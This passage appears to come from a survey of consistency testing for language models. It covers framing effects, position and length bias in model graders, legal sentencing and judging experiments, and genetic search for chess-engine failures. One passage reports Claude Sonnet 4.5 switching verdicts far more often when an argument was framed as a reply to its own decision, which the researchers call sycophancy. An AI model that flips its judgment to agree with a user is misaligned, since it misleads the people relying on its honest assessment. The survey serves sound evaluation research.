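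Another explanation is faulty scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of their apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring. For example, a program that expects "4" may mark "four" as wrong. Some tests are scored only on which option's text the model rates as most probable, not on the answer it writes. Scoring is less likely to explain Faghih and colleagues' results, because they treated equivalent numbers as the same answer and graded factual answers for correctness.

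Logic questions make it easier to see which wordings lead to inconsistent answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 families of equivalent questions. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families, but on only 50% of those with nested negations, such as "it is not true that no one failed". The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 60.3% of all families.

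Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's figure to 85.4%. It did not improve GPT-5.4 overall, because that model did better on nested negations but much worse on questions about quantities such as "all" and "some".

Reasoning has mixed effects on other tasks as well. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to how the instruction was worded, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL more sensitive. Testers should therefore use the same reasoning setting that the model will have in use.

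*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents that carry out tasks such as changing a flight booking. It used five rewordings of each task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, and the latest models handled rewordings modestly better, but many models still did worse on the reworded tasks. The paper divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. This ratio misses failures caused by rewording if the model also succeeds at reworded tasks it had originally failed.

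### The same odds, described as success or failure

Suppose one patient asks a model whether to have a treatment with a 60% chance of success, and another asks about the same treatment but describes it as having a 40% chance of failure. Both should get the same advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 such scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. They asked seven models to recommend for or against the action or to express uncertainty.

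The recommendation changed in 32.4% of the comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of comparisons. In the most common change, the answer was "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. The next most common change was from "yes" to "uncertain". A test that counted only switches between yes and no would have missed 98% of the changes, even though a patient might well turn down a treatment after hearing "no" instead of "uncertain".

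The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. No model was below 21%. In a smaller test with three of the models, answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons when the same prompt was repeated and in 34.3% when the description changed, so noise can't explain the result. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the recommendation changed in only 6.7% of cases. This suggests the models were responding to which outcome the prompt mentioned.

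This kind of framing also sways people, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981. Models may have learned this tendency from human writing, but this experiment did not test that. It also can't show which recommendation was better, because most of the scenarios leave out what the person values.

### Swapping two answers before a model grader

Model graders often compare two answers and choose the better one. To test whether order matters, the tester shows the grader the same pair twice, in opposite orders. The same answer should win both times. If the grader can't declare a tie and the winner changes, it chose the answer in the same position both times.

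Suppose a grader judges 100 pairs of answers in both orders and changes its verdict on 20 of them, a flip rate of 20%. On 16 of those pairs it chooses whichever answer came first, and on the other four it chooses whichever came second. If one answer in each pair is better, at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong.

An unbiased grader could also reverse some of its judgments because close pairs are hard to judge, but those reversals should favour the first and second positions about equally often. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would then have only about a 1.2% chance of occurring, so this grader is probably biased towards the first answer.

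We can also estimate the size of the bias. Let p be the chance that an answer wins when the grader sees it first, and q the chance that the same answer wins when the grader sees it second. If the two verdicts are independent, the grader picks the first position both times with probability p(1 − q) and the second position both times with probability (1 − p)q. The difference is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

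In the example, going first raises an answer's chance of winning by an average of 16 − 4 = 12 percentage points. Random variation adds equally to both kinds of reversal, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

Bias may have caused 12 of the reversals, but the other eight could come from either scatter or steady preferences that differ from pair to pair. For example, the grader might always favour the first answer when comparing computer code and the second when comparing essays. To tell which, the tester can repeat each order several times. A steady preference will show up on nearly every repeat, but scatter will not.

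*BayesJudge* (2026) reports real counts of this kind from SummEval, a collection of text summaries. The table leaves out ties and any pairs the grader judged consistently.

| Grader | First position both times | Second position both times | Other inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's bias almost always favours the same position, while much more of DeepSeek's inconsistency looks random. GPT-4o-mini favours the second position by ten to one here, but when it was the grader in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions. The direction of the bias can evidently depend on the task or the prompt, so testers need to measure it on the intended task.

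### An audit of 21 graders

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 model graders in March and April 2026. They measured position bias on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that human experts have also compared. Position bias here is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favor the first answer. Without ties, this is half the size of p − q, so the grader in the example above would score 6 percentage points. They also calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The table shows some of the results.

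| Grader | Position bias (percentage points) | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.0032 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.0034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 0.0007 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 0.0018 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 | 0.0030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0009 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 0.0011 |

Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias, but it was also the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same items again. A grader that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score for repeatability.

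Opposite preferences on different pairs can cancel out in the average bias, so the audit also reports flip rates for 16 of the graders. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to a little over half their MT-Bench levels.

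These differences between the two sets are consistent with *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which notes that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. If a grader can't easily tell which answer is better, position is more likely to affect the verdict. JudgeBench is hard for weaker models, but the strongest models may find it easier to identify a correct answer there than to choose between two reasonable chatbot replies.

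Newer graders seem to be less biased by the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts how many more verdicts change when the answers swap places than would change by chance. The excess was 37 and 21 per 100 for two graders from 2024, and 1 to 6 per 100 for five from 2026.

Position bias can still reappear on a different task. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a machine-learning research design with a copy that contained a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, which had almost no position bias in the audit, showed one of the most visible order effects on this task. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so these correct choices were mostly not lucky guesses.

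Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results don't show how those models behave with reasoning on. *Tampered ML* suggests that order can still matter when models reason. Even when models chose correctly in both orders, several were less confident and reasoned at greater length when the sound design came second.

### Longer answers

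The audit found little sign that graders still favour longer answers, as all 21 correlations with length were below 0.011. But it compared answers as they were, and a longer answer may be better because it contains more. A controlled test isolates length by adding padding to an answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with five models that were also in the audit. A positive score means a preference for the longer version. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. When the researchers instead cut content from an answer, all five models usually preferred the complete one, as they should.

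The low correlations in the audit therefore don't mean that padding has no effect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a program using only surface features of the MT-Bench answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes. If length is one of those features, even a fair grader's judgments should correlate somewhat with it, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting a value near zero.

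The five 2026 graders in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also reacted to length. When the test made the better answer longer, they changed 10 to 19 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain. Some may have penalised the padding rather than rewarded it. That would be reasonable if the grading instructions ask for concise answers, because padding is then a relevant change.

### Reordering a list of options

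To test a multiple-choice question, the tester reorders the options and records the text of the option the model chooses rather than its letter. Four options can appear in 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. Options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B" need rewriting, because their meaning depends on the order.

Testers can also reorder the scores on a grading scale or the evidence in a criminal case. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) lists the scores of a five-point scale in ten orders, so that each score appears equally often in each position.

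A model that keeps choosing option A may favour either the first position or the letter itself. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the effects of position and label by asking models to choose from numbered lists of up to 160 candidates. Most models chose mainly from the early part of the list. They still did so when the researchers reversed the numbering, giving the first candidates the highest numbers, so position mattered more than the number.

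Greater attention to the beginning of a long list doesn't seem to explain the models' preference for early candidates on its own. The researchers measured attention, the weights that a model gives to different parts of its input, and found that its distribution varied a great deal between models and list lengths, while the preference was much more uniform.

### Format, spelling and irrelevant sentences

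Formatting used to make a large difference in some tests. Faghih and colleagues cite earlier work by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial changes to a prompt's format shifted accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

Recent agents seem much less sensitive. Rabanser and colleagues changed the order of fields in a database's replies, the format of dates and the names of settings in the software that the agents used. Most of the 15 models did almost as well as before, though the study tested only some of the changes an agent might meet. The models may have done well because they are newer, or because these changes affected the agents' data and software, whereas Sclar and colleagues changed the format of the prompt itself.

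Even reformatting an input can change its meaning. The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, so the tester should check that the new format is unambiguous.

Spelling mistakes can affect a model because it reads text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. A misspelled word may break into different tokens, so the model receives a different input even though a person would hardly notice the change. *perturber* (2026) presents a tool that makes small edits like those a user could make by accident, and lists 12 multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it.

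The researchers picked those examples because the answers changed, so the examples don't show how often answers change. They also scored the models by which option's text was most probable, a method that Hua and colleagues found can exaggerate how sensitive models are to such changes. LLMORPH's misspelling tests give a failure rate, but the tests covered only older models, and the rate includes false alarms.

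An irrelevant sentence is a harder test if it looks relevant. Suppose a baker sells 40 loaves in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and a model has to work out the total. If we add "Six of the loaves were slightly burnt", the answer is still 65, but the model might subtract six and answer 59.

Faghih and colleagues cite an earlier study, *GSM-Symbolic*, in which similar irrelevant clauses caused large changes in performance on mathematics problems. One plausible cause is that school exercises rarely include unneeded numbers, so a model trained on them may learn to use every number in a problem. A tester can check this by adding a sentence without a number, such as "The bakery has a blue door". If the model fails only when the added sentence contains a number, that would support this explanation.

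## Legal decisions and facts that should not count

It is harder to tell which facts should make no difference in a court case than in a simple arithmetic problem, but the law specifies some of them. According to *Heart Versus Head* (2015), judicial oaths require judges to set aside their feelings towards the parties. Many countries also forbid courts to treat defendants differently because of their sex or ethnicity.

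These exclusions make invariance tests useful in law, where it is hard to check whether a decision is right. Two people who disagree about whether a thief should serve two years or four may still agree that the sentence should not depend on the thief's religion.

Whether a fact should count also depends on the legal question. A defendant's remorse should not affect whether the court finds that a punch broke the victim's jaw, but many courts consider remorse when choosing a sentence.

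### Changing one fact in a real case

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language models on Chinese criminal cases. They used 1,100 real court documents from a collection in which legal experts had already marked many facts about the people involved. They listed 65 kinds of fact that should not normally affect a sentence. Some concern the defendant or the victim, such as sex, age, ethnicity and education. Others concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the court broadcast the trial online.

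Suppose a document says that a man with a rural household registration stole a motorcycle worth 4,000 yuan. Household registration is an official status that classes Chinese citizens as rural or urban. The researchers would change "rural" to "urban" and leave every other detail the same. They sent each version to the model as a separate query so that it could not compare them. The 65 kinds of fact have 161 possible values in total, so the 1,100 documents make 177,100 versions.

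The researchers left out crimes for which the fact being tested could be legally relevant. A defendant's occupation, for example, is usually irrelevant to a theft, but it can be central to a charge of accepting bribes, because the law may treat officials differently.

Even a small edit can accidentally change something relevant. If a tester lowers a defendant's age from 19 to 17, the law may treat the defendant as a child. If the tester changes "he" to "she" in one sentence but not in the next, the text may seem to describe two people.

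The level of the court was one of the facts that most often shifted the models' sentences, but it is less obviously irrelevant. Higher courts usually handle more serious cases, so the level of the court may indicate how serious the authorities considered the crime. A model could reasonably use that information to predict the real sentence, but should ignore it when deciding what sentence the facts deserve.

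### Separating bias from inconsistency

The study measures inconsistency as the share of documents for which the model's output differs when one of these facts changes. The paper gives both 15% and 18% as the average at temperature 0. These figures include any noise that would have appeared if the researchers had sent the same text twice.

Inconsistency alone doesn't show bias. Suppose describing the defendant as rich instead of poor changes 20 prison sentences by six months each. If ten get longer and ten get shorter, the model shows no overall preference, but if all 20 get shorter, it favours the rich.

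To measure the overall shift, Hu, Xue and colleagues used a regression. For a fact with two possible values, it has the form

ln(months + 1) = a × (changed fact) + (document effect) + (random error)

The changed fact is coded as 0 in one version of a case and 1 in the other. The document effect accounts for everything the versions share, so the regression compares each case only with itself. Because the regression uses the logarithm of sentence length, a is roughly the proportional change in the sentence. If a is 0.05, the change makes sentences about 5% longer, or three months longer for a five-year sentence.

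With so many facts, some will seem to matter by chance. One value of each fact serves as the reference, which leaves 161 − 65 = 96 comparisons per model. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a model with no bias would produce about five significant results. If the comparisons were independent, ten or more would occur about 2% of the time. This figure is approximate because the comparisons reuse documents and reference versions.

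Of the 15 models tested at temperature 0, 14 had more significant results than chance could easily explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age did in only one model. The direction of the effects often matched biases that researchers have found in real courts. When the defendant's sex mattered, the models were generally more lenient towards women, and when household registration mattered, they tended to give rural defendants longer sentences.

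A count of significant results doesn't show how large the shifts are. With around a thousand documents in each comparison, even a shift of a few per cent could be significant. The models also made much larger errors that had nothing to do with these facts. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months.

Models that predicted real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. A likely reason is that those sentences contain the biases of human judges, which an accurate model may copy. Selecting a model only for its accuracy could therefore favor a more biased one.

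Models whose answers were more random showed fewer significant biases, and so did the same models when the researchers raised the temperature to 1. This doesn't make them fairer, because noise makes a real shift harder to detect.

Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, so the results may not hold for the best current models. But among those tested, newer models were not significantly less biased than older ones.

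### Sympathy and precedent

Experiments with human judges let researchers compare models with people on the same case. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had real judges decide a simulated appeal from a case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried people for war crimes committed in the 1990s.

The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether the lower court's decision followed or departed from precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point. Each judge saw one of the four combinations. The experiment tested invariance to the defendant's character, which should not have mattered, and sensitivity to precedent, which should have.

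Judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45% between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characters.

Only 31 US federal judges took part, about eight for each combination, and the precedent was deliberately weak, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. The effect of sympathy was large enough to detect even in such a small group.

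*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy, the opposite of the judges' pattern.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that it behaved like the students. Tech.co's *Study*, a news article about the experiment, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students in 85% of theirs. The article also claims that sympathy swayed the judges' decisions 65% of the time, but the experiment can't show this, because each judge decided only one version and nobody knows how any of them would have treated the other defendant. A model can decide all four versions without remembering the others, so a tester can compare its decisions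 directly.

In 2026, Posner and Saran published a second comparison, *Silicon Formalism*, which used GPT-5 and a more technical case. According to Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case involves a passenger hurt in a crash after a friend offered them a lift. The versions differ in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties are, and whether the law is a rule or a standard.

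The court must decide which state's law applies. A rule might require it to use the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might require the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which leaves more room for judgment.

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had already given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide this case. The researchers found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. GPT-5 followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did too, but some other models did not.

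| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | War-crimes appeal | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | War-crimes appeal | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | War-crimes appeal | Strong | None detected |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | Weak at best | None detected |
| GPT-5 | Car accident | Followed every time | None |

The table suggests that sympathy does not always sway judges. It affected their decisions in the war-crimes appeal but had no detectable effect in the accident case, perhaps because sympathy has less influence on a technical question about state law, or because the group of judges in that case was so small. The models' results also cover only two cases, and the models may have learned about both human experiments in training, since the experiments were published before the models that Posner and Saran tested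 came out.

### The order of the evidence

The order in which a court hears evidence should not change its view of a defendant's guilt. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested this with simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each began with the charge, followed by one block of evidence suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The researchers swapped the order of the two blocks and asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to rate the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

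In half of the trials, the researchers asked the model for a rating after the first block as well as at the end. This extra question adds no evidence, so it should not affect the final rating either. Each model made 720 final ratings, which the researchers compared with 715 from an earlier experiment with Polish legal professionals and lay people.

| Who rated | Ratings given | Innocence evidence last | Guilt evidence last | Difference |
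|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

In every row, the average rating was higher when the evidence of guilt came last. The effect was smallest for GPT-5.2. Its difference of 0.23 with a single rating may partly reflect the mix of cases, because the researchers assigned cases to conditions at random and the numbers did not balance exactly. But the researchers still found a clear effect of order for GPT-5.2 across both procedures after accounting for differences between cases.

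The extra rating moved people's final ratings further towards the evidence they had seen last, but it raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.70 when the evidence of innocence came last and by 1.27 when the evidence of guilt came last. If someone uses a model in stages, such as an early screening followed by a full review, the screening question alone could therefore lead the model to rate the defendant as guiltier.

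The researchers also tried telling the model to act as a legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating. For GPT-4o, only the instruction to take its time clearly reduced the effect of order, by about 0.3 points, and none of the three removed it. The instructions had little consistent effect on GPT-5.2.

These averages don't show how many verdicts would change. A shift from 2 to 3 when the order changes would not affect a defendant's verdict, but a one-point shift near the threshold for conviction could. A tester who cares about verdicts should ask the model for a verdict as well as a rating.

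### Should a better argument win?

A judge should ignore the order of the evidence, but it is less clear whether a judge should ignore the lawyers' skill. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied this using language models as both advocates and judges. They took 15 real appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Other models, or sometimes the same ones, then received the facts and two opposing arguments and judged the case.

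They tested 20 judge models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately, in 24,000 trials. For each trial, they randomly chose a case and arguments from two different advocates, so each advocate was equally likely to argue the stronger or the weaker side. If argument quality had no effect, every advocate would win about half the time.

The measure of how much a judge model favours one of two advocates is

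persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 of 100 trials and B wins 25, persuadability is 50/200 = 0.25, the amount by which A's success rate exceeds 50%. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one usually won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time.

The lower figures are closer to chance than they look. Each judge model judged about 100 trials for each pair of advocates in each version of the experiment. If it had picked winners at random, the advocate with more wins would still have won about 54 of the 100 on average. A result of 58% should therefore be compared with 54%, not 50%. Suttle and Lillis nevertheless found a statistically significant effect for every judge model.

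Such an effect would be unfair if it let the richer party buy a win. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) warns that highly persuadable models could give an advantage to people who can afford the best advocates, human or AI. But a judge who can't be persuaded is also a bad judge, because the right to a hearing would mean little if nothing a party said could change the outcome.

An advocate can do better by raising a legal point that the other advocate missed or by making the same point in more impressive language. Only the first gives the judge a good reason to decide differently. Replacing one advocate with another can change both the legal points and the language, so it is not a clean invariance test, and the 58% to 71% can't be read as an error rate.

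Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the effect of legal content from that of style by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should help them. Each model argued against itself, with the summary on one side only. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocate models and four judge models. If the summary made no difference and the eight results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the results share cases and advocates, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The advantage was small. Legal content seems to have played some part, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the rest was style.

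Incorrect legal content can also mislead models. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered the legal texts they gave to models, for example by changing the dates when a law applied. The models tended to rely too much on the altered texts, and larger models did so more. So a model that responds to new legal points may still fail to check whether they are true.

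A tester could separate style from content by having someone rewrite an advocate's argument more elegantly without changing its legal points. The verdict should stay the same. For a directional test, the tester could add a sound new point for one side, which should not make that side lose.

### Swapping the parties

Suttle and Lillis also ran a true invariance test on the judge models by reversing the order of the two parties and their arguments. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some of these changes could be noise, so the researchers compared them with how consistently each model decided the same cases without any arguments.

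Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave its most common answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two calls would disagree on 8% to 15% of cases, depending on how the less common answers were spread. The last column of the table gives this range for five of the judge models.

| Judge model | Winner changed after reversal | First party won | Expected disagreement on repeats, without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
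| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 11.2% | 51.3% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 13.8% | 52.6% | 11–20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 18.1% | 43.5% | 3–6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 12–21% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 28–40% |

Reversing the order of the arguments clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2, but noise alone could explain the changes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and this version of GPT-5.1. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the effect of order goes beyond ordinary instability in almost all the models, which seems too strong for Gemini and GPT-5.1. A better baseline would repeat the same arguments in the same order.

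GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was easy to persuade, but apparently couldn't identify the better of two opposing arguments. It changed its verdict in 82% of cases when given an argument for only the other side, and its verdict changed after reversal more often than if it had been chosen by coin toss. Its average persuadability was still the lowest of all, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hard to persuade.

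In the one-sided test, verdicts also depended on how the argument was presented, which has little to do with the law. The researchers first asked each model to decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. In one version, the argument came with the facts in a fresh prompt. In the other, it came as a reply to the model's own decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more thinking changed its verdict in 11% of cases in the fresh prompt and in 55% when the argument came as a reply. For GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, the rate fell from 17% to 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When two advocates argue opposite sides, there is no single user position to agree with.

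These results don't show whether the models are worse than people. Suttle notes that nobody has run the same experiment on human judges. Also, the cases had divided real appeal courts, and a good argument can make the most difference in such cases.

### Formalists and realists

Legal formalists believe a judge should apply the law to the facts and ignore everything else. By that standard, sympathy should not have affected the war-crimes appeal, so GPT-4o did better than the human judges. Legal realists hold that judges also draw on experience, fairness and social context, and some think judges are right to.

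Posner and Saran argue for the realist view. Norton and Rapoport, in *Cyber-U*, quote their claim that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, and a judge who notices that a rule would produce an absurd result can decline to apply it.

They also argue that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than experienced judges, because it decided the appeal much as law students did, and judges are presumably better at judging than students. This argument is weaker than it looks, because judges may be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's character.

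Formalists can point to the judges' written reasons, which were about precedent and policy. If the judges had believed that the defendant's character was a good reason to decide the appeal differently, they could have said so, and the losing side could have answered. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports Posner's reply, from an April 2026 lecture, that there is a gap between how judges decide cases and how they justify them in public, and that AI models learn only the public version. That gap may explain why the written reasons left out sympathy, but it doesn't show that sympathy led to better decisions.

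The accident case also fits poorly with the realists' view. The judges often failed to follow the law, but there was no sign that sympathy was the reason. According to the law school's report, some of them made factual or legal mistakes. Others may have used the discretion that a standard allows. Judges can therefore depart from the law because of wisdom, bias or error, and the verdict alone doesn't show which.

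The law sometimes gives judges discretion that leaves room for sympathy. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, tells Rapoport that bankruptcy judges have limited power to do what is fair. But if the law and the evidence require a result that would set a bad precedent, Norton would still reach it ("hold my nose and do it"). A tester could likewise count an effect of sympathy as an error only on questions where the law leaves no room for it.

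An invariance test measures how far a system departs from a chosen rule, but it can't show whether the rule is right. Suppose a formalist and a realist assess the same four GPT-4o verdicts. GPT-4o passes under the formalist's rule, that the verdict must be the same for both defendants, but fails under the realist's rule, that the sympathetic defendant should have a better chance.

Posner and Saran (2025) report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that GPT-4o still followed precedent when they told it to take sympathy into account and when, in another prompt, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. When it mentioned the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. A formalist would call this a pass under the original instructions, but it was a failure to follow the instructions once they said that sympathy should count.

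### A worse record that wins bail

Formalists and realists can still agree on some directional tests. They may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail, but neither would release someone because of an extra crime. Fluri and colleagues tested this in 2023 with records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected for an investigation into software that predicts reoffending. Each record included a suspect's demographic details, reason for arrest, and number and type of earlier crimes.

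For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers made ten altered records. They changed the number of earlier crimes, or switched the current charge between a misdemeanor (a less serious crime) and a felony (a more serious one), and left the demographic details alone. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail, with yes, no and undecided as the possible answers.

In 78 of the 1,560 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. In one case, it would have released the suspect if they had committed an additional crime. These records did not show that suspects had always turned up for trial, which could have been a reasonable ground for granting bail on a longer record.

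Each suspect had ten altered records, so the 5% is higher than the failure rate for a single comparison, just as the seven transformations of each board raised Leela's figure. But only suspects whom the model had originally refused bail could count towards the 78, so the share among those suspects was higher than 5%. Some of the switches may also have been noise.

GPT-3.5-turbo was much more consistent in the bail tests than in the forecasting tests. Fluri and colleagues think this is because a bail record contains only a few facts, which makes it easier for a model to apply a simple rule consistently.

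## Searching for rare failures

Some failures are so rare that random testing takes a long time to find them. If a system breaks a rule on 0.05% of inputs, 10,000 random pairs will reveal about five failures, though chance could put the count anywhere from one to ten. At a minute per pair, the test would take a week, or about 33 hours of computing per failure.

Five failures may be enough, because a single violation of an exact relation proves the system is inconsistent. Random testing also works well when failures are common. GPT-4 failed 14% of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran. At that rate, 10,000 random pairs would produce about 1,400 violations. A directed search uses earlier results or knowledge of the system to choose the next input. It is worth considering when a tester needs many examples of a rare failure, or when random testing has found none.

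A directed test that takes four times as long as a random one must fail more than four times as often to find more failures per hour. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares random testing with an ideal method that sorts inputs into groups that behave alike and tests each group once. Random testing wastes time retesting groups it has already covered, but rarely at the start. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the ideal method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test to cover 90% of the inputs sooner. Böhme and Paul therefore suggest starting with random tests and switching when the other method is expected to find more per unit of time.

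An improvement that takes less effort is to spread out the random tests. In *PSALM*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) divide the inputs into groups and draw tests from each in proportion to its size. For example, if a quarter of a court's cases are thefts, a quarter of the tests use thefts. They prove that this is never worse at detecting faults than purely random selection, however the tester divides the inputs.

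### Breeding inconsistent chess positions

Fluri and colleagues searched for Leela's failures with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. They looked for boards on which a half-turn, which should make no difference, changed Leela's score as much as possible. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random boards without pawns or castling rights, giving both sides the same four pieces.
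2. Score each board by the gap between Leela's evaluations of the board and of its half-turned copy.
3. Draw a tenth of the boards at random and keep the one with the largest gap. Repeat this to choose the parents of the next generation.
4. Pair the parents and exchange some of their pieces. If both players have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the knights and bishops may trade places.
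5. Make a small random change to each board, such as moving a piece, turning the board or changing whose move it is.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new boards.

The algorithm restarted with 1,000 new boards after at most 20 generations and stopped once it had analysed 50,000 positions. It needed only Leela's scores, not access to the neural network.

The method works only if failures cluster, because otherwise the descendants of a failing board would fail no more often than random boards. For example, if Leela misses a strong rook move on one board, it may miss the same move when a bishop stands one square further away.

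The researchers ran the search three times with Leela at 1,600 nodes per position and compared it with a random search of the same number of boards. The table gives the share of boards with a gap above each threshold.

| Search | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
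| Genetic, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Genetic, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

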